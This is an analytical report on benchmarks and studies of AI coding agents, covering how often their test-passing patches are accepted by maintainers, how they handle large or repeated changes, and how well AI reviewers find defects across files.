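A long change can also be a symptom of failure. *TensorBench* (2026) tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, and all but one changed more lines in failed attempts than in successful ones. The agent Codex 5.3 changed a median of 758 lines in failures and 485 in successes. It also made 13 separate edits in a typical failure but only 5 in a typical success, so it may have added code while trying to repair its own mistakes. In that case, the length didn't cause the failure. Qwen3's failed changes were also longer,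 but it made about the same number of edits either way, so it may have failed on tasks that needed more code.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tests refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 edited about the right number of files when a task needed up to five, but stopped too early on larger tasks. About 90% of the human-made changes touched 20 files or fewer, while 90% of the agents' changes touched 10 or fewer.

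The agents often found and edited the main files correctly but missed other code that called them, along with settings, documentation and test data. In the online shop from the first section, an agent might correctly change `price_with_tax` from pounds to pence and update the checkout to match, but miss the refund page, so customers would get the wrong refund.

Some tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 describe a bug in one part of a program but require the agent to fix the same bug in another part too. Solutions in this version change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between the versions, while Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version also has 43% more essential requirements, so the larger size of its tasks may explain only part of the drop.

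### The value of a specification that an agent can run

MirrorCode's agents wrote far more code than those in most other tests, but they could also find out exactly what the code should do. For example, one part of a rebuilt gotree might read a family tree correctly while another part prints its branches in the wrong order. Both parts might pass the agent's own tests, but the final output would differ from the original program's. The agent could see this, look for the cause and try again.

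The same advantage exists when programmers move software to a new language, because the old program can serve as a reference, as in the Bun and GitHub rewrites discussed later. Faria and colleagues' experiment with Dafny suggests that feedback also matters, since error messages helped the models far more than extra attempts did.

A precise written description may help even if the agent can't see the tests. Cognition gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent has to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to run at least 5,000 times faster. The prompt states this target, lists the features the agent can leave out, and gives details such as how to treat the values 1 and True. Cognition thinks models have become very good at following instructions like these and are weaker at working out what a user wants but hasn't written down.

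Cognition sells a coding agent and designed its benchmark around this weakness, but DeepSWE is consistent with Cognition's view. Although DeepSWE's prompts are short, a short prompt can be precise if it refers to a familiar rule. The ABS task, for example, is clear because Python already uses the notation `value[start:end:step]`.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the specification, because the tasks, models and budgets also differ. A more direct experiment would give MirrorCode's agents only the documentation, without the original program or any tests, and measure how far their scores fell. For now, MirrorCode is strong evidence that agents can build large programs when they can check the required behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can build new software with no original to copy. In Real-SWE's billing task, for example, an agent can try out the tax service but has no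 correct version of the company's program to compare with its own.

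## Does a change that passes its tests fit the codebase?

Changes that pass their tests often don't fit the codebase. In a March 2026 METR study, maintainers of open-source projects rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human code. The newest model in that study is over a year old, and current ones probably do better. But agents still have trouble with changes that are large or build on one another. They complete far fewer of these than single bug fixes, and they often break features that used to work.

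### What maintainers accepted

A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into its code. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which patches were written by AI, though they may sometimes have guessed.

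The main results cover patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted every patch that failed them as rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers looked at a few failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that its model had trouble with.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so a 34% acceptance rate makes a model look worse than it is. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

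METR reports an average gap of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The other figures in this table follow from those two gaps.

| Average for the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the patch passed the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Tasks where maintainers accepted the patch | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

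After the adjustment, maintainers accepted about 58% of the patches that passed (33.4 divided by 57.6).

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% range is about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap anywhere from 15 to 29 points. METR's error estimate for the gap leaves out this uncertainty. The gap varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Because there was only one pytest maintainer, we can't tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that person's.

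### Why they rejected patches that passed

Maintainers could reject a patch because its core function failed, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Suppose a patch is meant to fix a rounding error in the online shop's `price_with_tax`. Its core function fails if some prices still round the wrong way. It breaks other code if prices are now right but the refund page crashes. Its code quality is poor if everything works but the patch duplicates a rounding function the project already has.

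The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to do their main job. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate. On many tasks where the earlier model had failed the tests, it produced a working patch that maintainers rejected for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

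The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many rejections were for basic functional errors and not just style. Functional errors are more worrying because a programmer can tidy up working code before merging it, but an error that the tests miss may go unnoticed until the program is in use.

Only the second reason is directly about the rest of the codebase. But poor quality can also come from not knowing the codebase well, for example when an agent ignores a project's conventions or reimplements something that already exists.

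### How far the result applies

METR gave the agents one attempt per task, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks feedback or better prompts could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

Maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated checks that projects normally run on each pull request, because METR couldn't provide these for old versions of the code. They had to rely on reading the patches and on being told that the patches had passed the tests. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because the agents hadn't been told to write any.

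The human patches for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, so the study's results apply mostly to short fixes. The gap could be wider for larger changes, because more can go wrong in them.

It's unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better* objects that the data stop just before a jump in quality that many users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

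Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark, whose second version appeared in the previous section. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what would make them accept or refuse a solution to each task. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a change may touch, or require that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect the bug. A language model judges readability and style.

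One task is to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to the error output. The program prints exactly what it should, so no test of its current behaviour could catch the problem. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file.

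Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are based on written criteria rather than a maintainer's review of each patch, and Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors. Human code might not score very well either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found unhandled edge cases in the merged versions. METR's maintainers also rejected almost a third of human patches.

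Maintainers' accounts of 2026 are mixed. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that AI is involved in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. Andrew Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, where open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) says he still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. The two projects attract different contributors, and one user account opened 12 DataFusion pull requests in under three hours, so Lamb may be seeing careless use of AI more than the best that agents can do.

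### Three tests of larger and repeated changes

METR's maintainers judged each patch alone, but a codebase is built through many changes. Three benchmarks try to measure how agents handle that longer process. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) sets one large update per task, while *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) set a series of changes. In the table, a commit is a saved change to a repository.

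| | SWE-EVO | SWE-CI | SlopCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A release of a human-written project | An early version of a human-written project | None at first, then the agent's own code |
| What the agent must do | Make all the changes in the next release at once | Work towards a later version in up to 20 rounds | Meet 3 to 8 specifications, one after another |
| Number of tasks | 48, from 7 projects | 100, from 68 projects | 36, with 196 steps in total |
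| Size of the human-written change | 20.9 files and 611 lines on average | At least 500 lines, from an average of 71 commits over 233 days | No human version |

All three used Python. Chen and colleagues don't say how many files the SWE-CI changes touch, and in SlopCodeBench the agent decides how to divide its program.

### A whole release at once

GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO. Its instructions in SWE-EVO were the project's release notes and the text of any linked bug reports and pull requests. To succeed, it had to pass all the tests for both new and old features, an average of 874 tests per task.

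Much of the drop could come from the number of changes in a release. If a release contained five independent fixes, each as hard as a typical SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 would get them all right about 20% of the time (0.728 to the power of 5). Many releases contain more than that. The tasks that no system solved averaged 14.8 linked pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. So SWE-EVO doesn't show whether agents find each change harder when it is part of a release.

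Le and colleagues also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to identify the main cause of each failure from the agents' records. It attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to misread or neglected instructions, and almost none to broken syntax or trouble using tools. Nobody has checked these labels against human judgement. If they are right, GPT-5 could write the code but often misunderstood what the release notes required.

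The best score on *SWE-EVO* is uncertain. The paper's text gives it as 25%, for GPT-5.4, but the results also list the open-weight model GLM-4.7 at 39.6% in one agent program and 4.2% in another. A score of 39.6% means 19 of the 48 tasks were solved, so the share that no system solved would be at most about 60%. Le and colleagues put that share at roughly 64%, so either the GLM results came later or one of the figures is wrong. Small differences mean little with only 48 tasks, since the 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% is about 15% to 39%.

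### Twenty rounds of maintenance

SWE-CI splits the work between two agents. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the tests the code should pass but doesn't, and writes up to five requirements in ordinary language. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests. The benchmark runs them between rounds, and the work ends when every test passes or after 20 rounds. A later release has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

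Most of the 20 models tested caused at least one regression, making a test fail that used to pass, in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions entirely in more than half of the tasks.

Even infrequent mistakes can produce such low rates. An agent with a 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would complete 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time (0.93 to the power of 20). Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, which gives them fewer chances to break anything. A rate per round would separate how often a model causes regressions from how many rounds it takes.

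The main score, EvoScore, tracks progress over time. If the early version passes 100 tests and the target version passes 150, an agent that reaches 140 has closed 80% of the gap and scores 0.8 for that round. If it drops to 90, it has broken a tenth of what worked and scores −0.1. EvoScore averages the rounds, with the option of giving later rounds more weight:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

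where aᵢ is the score in round i, N is the number of rounds (so aₙ is the last score), and γ sets the weights. Take one agent that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in three rounds, and another that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With γ = 1, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the improving agent gets 0.69 and the declining one 0.51.

Chen and colleagues present this as a measure of maintainability, reasoning that well-structured code is easier to change later. This is only partly convincing, since an agent can also improve late because it started slowly, whatever the structure of its code. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company in every case, and the largest gains came from models released in 2026.

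Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human version on tasks that the agents completed. Most models followed formatting and naming rules better than the human programmers. But all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that penalises complicated logic, even though they changed fewer lines. The agents may have added new behaviour to existing functions where people had used extra lines to reorganise the code.

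### Agents that extend their own code

In SlopCodeBench, agents extend code they designed themselves, whereas in SWE-EVO and SWE-CI they work on projects that human programmers had already designed. One SlopCodeBench task is to build a tool for searching code. The first specification covers searching Python files, the second adds two more languages, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python will have a lot to rewrite.

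At each step, the agent gets the new specification and its earlier code, but it has no memory of writing that code and never sees the tests. A step counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that step and for every earlier one.

GPT-5.5 had the best result, solving 14.8% of steps. None of the 15 models completed any task from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did much better on easier criteria, passing the basic tests, which cover what the specification states or shows directly, in 66.8% of steps and all the new tests in 28.1%. So in almost half of the steps where its program met every new requirement, the program failed an older one. Some of these failures were regressions, but others were old mistakes that the agent had never fixed and couldn't have known about, because the tests were hidden.

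Orlanski and colleagues also measured the structure of the code. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of different routes through a function and goes up by one with each added "if". A function's weight is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10.

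For example, a 100-line function with complexity 20 has a weight of 200. Ten 25-line functions with complexity 4 have a weight of 20 each, or 200 together, so a program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%. If an agent adds a feature by growing the large function to 144 lines and complexity 30, that function's weight rises to 360 and the program's erosion to 64%. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly grew its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, with nearly identical code for each of seven options.

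The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Duplication accounted for nearly all the increase in verbosity.

| Code | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Steps solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 human-led Python projects | 34% | 19% | Not applicable |
| All agents | 68% | 44% | 14.8% at best |
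| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt asking for clean code | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |

The comparison with human code is somewhat unfair to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues based many of the wasteful patterns on agents' habits, so the measure is better at finding those than human ones. The agents' programs are also new and fairly small, while many of the human projects have been cleaned up over years.

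Asking for clean code brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average and its verbosity close to the human average. The agents' code started out cleaner but still usually got worse from step to step. However, the cleaner programs solved fewer steps. Untidy code is therefore probably not the main reason that agents fail within eight steps. It could matter more over hundreds of changes, when agents or people have to find their way around a much larger program.

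None of the three benchmarks compares making a change first with making the same change fiftieth. The closest result, which Orlanski and colleagues cite, comes from a benchmark that chains agents' work across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

### AI-written code in real projects

If agents were making real codebases much worse, we might see it in the history of open-source projects. Orlanski and colleagues compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the human-led projects they studied. Typically, erosion rose by only 1.4 percentage points and verbosity, which includes duplication, by 0.2. Erosion was higher after that date in 59% of the projects. But erosion tends to rise as projects age, with or without AI, and nobody knows how much of the newer code AI wrote.

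*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after they were merged and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. At the time of merging, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others, so a reviewer would have had little basis for telling them apart.

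This difference doesn't prove that agents write worse code. Developers may give agents tasks that need more follow-up. They may also check an agent's work more closely and so find more of its faults. Comparing work within the same repository removes some differences between projects, but it doesn't account for how developers choose tasks or how closely they check the work.

People also influence the agents' results before a merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests and concludes that the outcome alone gives too little information about the agent, because a merge can depend on a reviewer's feedback or on a person changing the code.

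It is often hard to tell which code is AI-written. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which examined files that automate building and running software, found 27,842 agent pull requests that didn't disclose the agent and 10,779 that did. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that submitters had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label, and some went by intuition. When researchers comparing AI and human code count undisclosed AI code as human, the two groups look more alike than they are.

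Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running the merged code and checking whether it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) did this for 30 agent-written changes that maintainers had merged to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the intended speedup on their main task, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Nearly half changed what the program did on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code.

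## Do AI reviewers miss defects that depend on other files?

AI reviewers miss many defects that depend on other files, but they also miss many that are visible in the changed lines. In the most detailed test so far, *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models that couldn't open the repository found an average of 40% of the problems visible in a single block of changes and 31% of those that required wider knowledge of the project. When the same models worked as agents, they found far fewer problems overall, and the gap disappeared. Problems that depend on other files are clearly rarer in the test data, but the evidence that they are harder to find is weaker, partly because the people and models who compiled the data probably missed the hardest ones.

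### How much a diff can show

If a pull request changes an online shop's `price_with_tax` from pounds to pence, the diff can look right because the fault only shows in the checkout file, which the pull request doesn't change.

To find out how often reviewers need to look beyond the diff, Zhang and colleagues collected 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories in ten languages. None changes more than 1,000 lines. The answer key has 1,505 review comments, each describing a real problem, and 391 of them came from the original GitHub discussions. Six language models wrote most of the others, and a team of 80 software engineers checked the models' comments. At least two engineers also labelled each comment with how much code a reviewer would need to see to write it. In the table, a hunk is one continuous block of changes in a diff.

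| What the reviewer needs | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One hunk | 754 | 50.1% |
| The whole file that contains the hunk | 518 | 34.4% |
| The wider repository | 233 | 15.5% |

If these labels are right, a perfect reviewer who saw one hunk at a time would find 50.1% of the defects, and one who saw the whole of each changed file would find 84.5%.

The limit for a reviewer who reads the entire diff is probably higher than 50.1%, because most pull requests have several hunks. If a pull request changes both a function and the code that calls it, a reviewer can compare the two hunks and spot a mismatch that neither shows alone. The "wider repository" group also includes problems that a reviewer could find from the pull request's title or description, such as a change that doesn't do what its author promised. The number of problems that depend on other files is therefore somewhat below 233.

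### Recall with and without the repository

The test covered five of the six models that had helped write the answer key. In the setting without added context, each model received one hunk of the diff at a time, with the pull request's title and description. In the agent setting, it ran inside Claude Code and could open any file. Another model judged whether each comment described a problem in the key.

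| Model | Hunk, no added context | File, no added context | Repository, no added context | Hunk, agent | File, agent | Repository, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 43.8% | 42.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 32.4% | 36.9% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 33.8% | 22.6% | 17.6% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
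| GLM-4.7 | 31.4% | 24.9% | 21.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Average | 40.2% | 32.9% | 31.4% | 6.1% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Without added context, every model did best on problems visible in the diff hunk. Most of the drop in performance was between those problems and ones that required reading the rest of the file. Problems that required the wider repository were only slightly harder to find than the file-level ones, and DeepSeek found more of the repository-level problems than the file-level ones.

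GPT-5.2 found 100 of the 233 problems without seeing the code needed to confirm them. It probably inferred some from the title and description, and a model can also guess. If a reviewer sees a call to an unfamiliar function and writes "this may return nothing, so check for that", the comment will match the answer key whenever the function can return nothing. The labels describe what a reviewer needs to confirm a problem, but a reviewer who writes enough comments will identify some problems without confirming them.

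Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents show the opposite trend, doing better on problems that need more context. This is true of DeepSeek and Qwen, but GLM did worse, and Claude did best on the middle group. The counts are also small. DeepSeek's 8.0% is about 19 problems, and GPT-5.2's 3.5% is eight. We can say with confidence only that the agents show no clear drop as problems need more context.

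### Many doubtful comments or a few good ones

Without added context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 8.7% and a recall of 42.9%. As an agent, it had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. These figures imply that it wrote roughly 7,400 comments on the 200 pull requests without added context, or 37 on each, and 645 of them matched the answer key. As an agent, it wrote about 380, or two on each, and about 150 matched. A programmer would have to read 11 or 12 comments to find each match in the first case, and two or three in the second.

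Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude's F1 score is 14.5% without added context and 16.1% as an agent, although the two setups behave very differently as reviewers. Which one is better depends on how their comments are checked. A team that can check them quickly, such as by writing a test for each suspected bug, might prefer the longer list, but a programmer who has to investigate each comment by hand will probably start ignoring it.

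The agent's higher precision may come as much from its instructions as from its access to the repository. Its prompt ruled out uncertain findings, style preferences and general concerns about code quality. But 626 of the comments in the answer key (42%) are about readability and ease of maintenance, which were explicitly requested in the other conditions. Even on defects that could make a program crash or behave wrongly, Claude's recall was only 17.1% as an agent, compared with 46.4% without added context. The instruction not to report uncertain findings could explain much of this difference, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may also focus too much on other files and overlook obvious problems in the code under review. Running the agent with the other prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

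The other four models gained much less precision from working as agents, and GPT-5.2 rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, so it may suit Claude better than competing models. In examples the researchers examined, Claude searched for all the places that called a changed function, while Qwen often checked one or two and assumed the rest were the same.

The agent's recall is also uncertain. An overall figure of 10.1% can't be right if recall at the three levels was 12.0%, 16.8% and 13.8%, because an average can't be lower than every value in it. Weighting the levels by number of comments gives 13.9%, and so does weighting the results by type of problem.

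### An incomplete answer key

Precision is probably higher than these figures suggest, because a correct comment counts as wrong if the answer key doesn't include it. In AACR-Bench, 1,145 of the problems in the key were found by at least one of six models, and 1,027 of those (90%) were found by only one. Because the models overlapped so little, a seventh would probably find many more real problems that nobody has listed.

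One of the comments that Zhang and colleagues present as a mistake also looks correct. A pull request contained the line `if ty.lower().find("cha")`, apparently to check whether a database column holds text. In Python, `find` returns the position of one piece of text inside another, or −1 if it isn't there, and Python treats every number except zero as true. The check therefore succeeds for a type called "integer", which doesn't contain "cha", and fails for one called "char", which starts with it. Claude pointed this out, but the researchers classed its comment as speculation.

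The tested models also had an advantage, so a new model of equal ability would get a lower score. For example, a problem that only GPT-5.2 found is in the answer key because GPT-5.2 found it, and GPT-5.2 will probably find it again.

The most serious limitation for cross-file defects is that the key can only contain problems that a human reviewer or one of the six models noticed. Suppose a pull request adds the shop's `import_balances` function, which breaks the rule that balances must match the ledger. If the original reviewers and all six models missed this defect, it isn't in the key, and missing it doesn't lower a reviewer's recall.

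### Does extra context make reviews worse?

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models three pieces of code retrieved from the repository. They report that adding code found by keyword search lowered Claude's precision from 8.7% to 5.8%, and they take this as a sign that extra context can be harmful.

That result appears to come from a labelling error. Combining each model's recall at the three levels should give its overall recall. For the keyword search, each model's combined figure instead exactly matches the overall recall the paper lists for a different model. DeepSeek's results appear under Claude's name, for example, and Claude's appear under GPT-5.2's. With the names corrected, the search left Claude's results almost unchanged, with a precision of 8.8% and a recall of 43.6%. No model's recall moved by more than 1.3 percentage points. An embedding search also made little difference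 to recall, apart from a three-point drop for Qwen.

The searches may have made so little difference because they often returned irrelevant code. For one pull request, the three pieces returned were a plural rule from a translation file, the fragment `function()` and the text `33319:`. Searching for similar code may also be less useful for reviewing code than for writing it. A model writing a function can learn from any example of how the project does things, but a reviewer needs the particular code that a change affects.

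Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, makes a stronger claim, that extra context made all eight tested models worse at review. The benchmark has 350 pull requests from 65 repositories, mostly in Python, and its answer key consists of comments that human reviewers wrote at the time. Kumar tested the models on 100 of the pull requests. From the diff alone, they found between 21% and 31% of the problems that people had raised. (The paper's summary says 15% to 31%, but its results don't include any figure below 21%.)

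Kumar sorted the pull requests into three types based on where a reviewer would find evidence of a problem. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine several measures.

| Model | Where the evidence is | Diff only | With file content | "Full" context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changed lines | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rest of the same file | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
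| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other files | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Changed lines | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Rest of the same file | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Other files | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | Changed lines | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rest of the same file | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | Other files | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Sonnet's and DeepSeek's scores on problems that involve the rest of the same file fell by half or more when the models received code from that file. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention. For two of the three models, scores on problems in other files barely changed.

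But the "full" context is only about 2,500 tokens long, which is at most a few hundred lines of code. The diff-only prompt has about 2,000 tokens and the middle one 2,200. A reviewer with the repository open could read hundreds of times as much, so the experiment can't measure the effect of repository access. The models also don't always see the whole diff, because each prompt includes at most four changed files and the median pull request in the benchmark changes six. The extra code may have crowded out part of the diff, since Kumar's design reserves at least 400 tokens for code from the changed files but the middle prompt is only about 200 tokens longer than the diff-only one.

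The scores could have fallen even if the models found just as many problems. The score adds 0.40 times recall and 0.25 times precision, then subtracts 0.25 times the share of comments that are fabricated (those describing code or bugs that don't exist). It also includes smaller bonuses and penalties. Sonnet's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with file content. A rise of 22 percentage points in the share of fabricated comments would be enough to cause that, even if Sonnet found every problem it had found before. Kumar gives recall only for the diff-only prompt, so we can't tell whether Sonnet found fewer problems or fabricated more comments.

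The decline is also less steady than the paper says. All eight models scored lower with "full" context than with the diff alone, but the two Mistral models improved between the second prompt and the third.

The split by type is also unreliable. In one place, Kumar says that 34% of the pull requests have problems visible in the changed lines, 40% need the rest of the file and 26% involve other files. In the dataset's own statistics, the figures are 66%, 21% and 12%. The second set is probably right, because it matches the counts for each language. More importantly, the sorting relies on whether human comments fall on changed lines. If a reviewer attaches the comment "this will overcharge customers at checkout" to a changed line in `price_with_tax`, the problem is counted as visible in the changed lines, even though the reviewer had to know about another file to see it.

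Human review comments also make an incomplete answer key. Only 26% of the problems in AACR-Bench's key came from the original reviews, which suggests that reviewers don't mention many of the problems in the code. SWE-PRBench gives no credit for a correct comment that no human made. A second human reviewer would also miss some of the problems the first one raised. Kumar cites earlier work to suggest that such a reviewer might find 50% to 70% of them, but no human took this test.

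Kumar recommends giving AI reviewers only the diff, but the experiment supports a narrower recommendation to avoid filling a very short prompt with automatically chosen excerpts. The eight models could not search for code themselves, and the instructions told them to report only problems they could trace to a line in the prompt, so they were not supposed to report suspected faults in unseen files.

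### Reviews that take several rounds

In real code reviews, a reviewer often raises a problem, the author changes the code, and the reviewer looks again. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built MCR-Bench from 2,269 such reviews in five languages, averaging 3.8 rounds each. At each round, the model receives the current diff, any linked bug reports and the discussion so far. It must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, fixed or reintroduced.

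Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall, at 63.0%, with a precision of 57.9%. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 56.1% and a precision of 62.2%. These figures are much higher than those in the other two benchmarks, but the task is easier because the answer key lists defects that human reviewers raised, and the model can often find these defects by reading the earlier discussion.

Recall varied by type of defect. On average, the seven models found 55.8% of missing checks, such as code that doesn't handle an error, 49.9% of faults in a program's logic, and 44.6% of interface defects, which concern how components interact. Interface defects seem somewhat harder to find than the first two types, but recall was lower still for problems with outside systems (40.7%) and suggestions to move or split code (39.1%). An interface defect can lie within a single file, so these figures are at best indirect evidence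 about cross-file dependencies.

The causes of the models' mistakes provide more direct evidence. Four programmers examined the defects the models missed and attributed 23.4% to overlooking a dependency on another file or an effect elsewhere in the program. Another 25.1% were defects from earlier rounds that the model had stopped tracking, and 22.3% required an understanding of what the code was supposed to do. In 15.2%, the model treated a partial fix as complete, and in 6.5% it accepted the author's claims without checking them.

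We can't tell whether cross-file defects are harder to find without knowing what share of all defects they made up, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. The seven models missed an average of about 53% of all defects. If cross-file defects made up 23.4% of all defects, the same as their share of missed defects, the models missed them at the same rate as any others. If they made up only 15.5%, the share in AACR-Bench that needs the wider repository, the models missed about 80% of them (0.234 × 0.53 / 0.155).

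Long reviews also cause errors. Haiku's F1 score fell from 65% in the second round to 53% in the sixth. In 32.5% of the false alarms, a model lost track of which version of the code was current and reported a defect the author had already fixed. An agent that reviews a codebase over months could make the same mistake, particularly if it relies on old comments instead of rereading the code.

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SWR-Bench, which has 1,000 manually verified pull requests and provides the full project as context. That context is closer to what a human reviewer can see than SWE-PRBench's short prompts. But SWR-Bench covers only Python and doesn't label how much of the project each problem requires, according to Zhang and colleagues, so it can't separate cross-file defects from the rest.

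### Newer models and teams of reviewers

All the models in these results are old. The most relevant work on newer ones is *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark GitHub published in October 2026. It tests review agents on representative GitHub pull requests and draws its answers from several sources. Using several sources should reduce the main weakness of SWE-PRBench, which counts a problem only if the original reviewers mentioned it.

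GitHub has since redesigned the reviewer in Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Several AI reviewers now examine the same change independently, and Copilot combines their comments into one review. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that the most expensive version uses eight reviewers. 송 (2026) reports in the Korean-language article *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* that, with a budget of $3, mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%.

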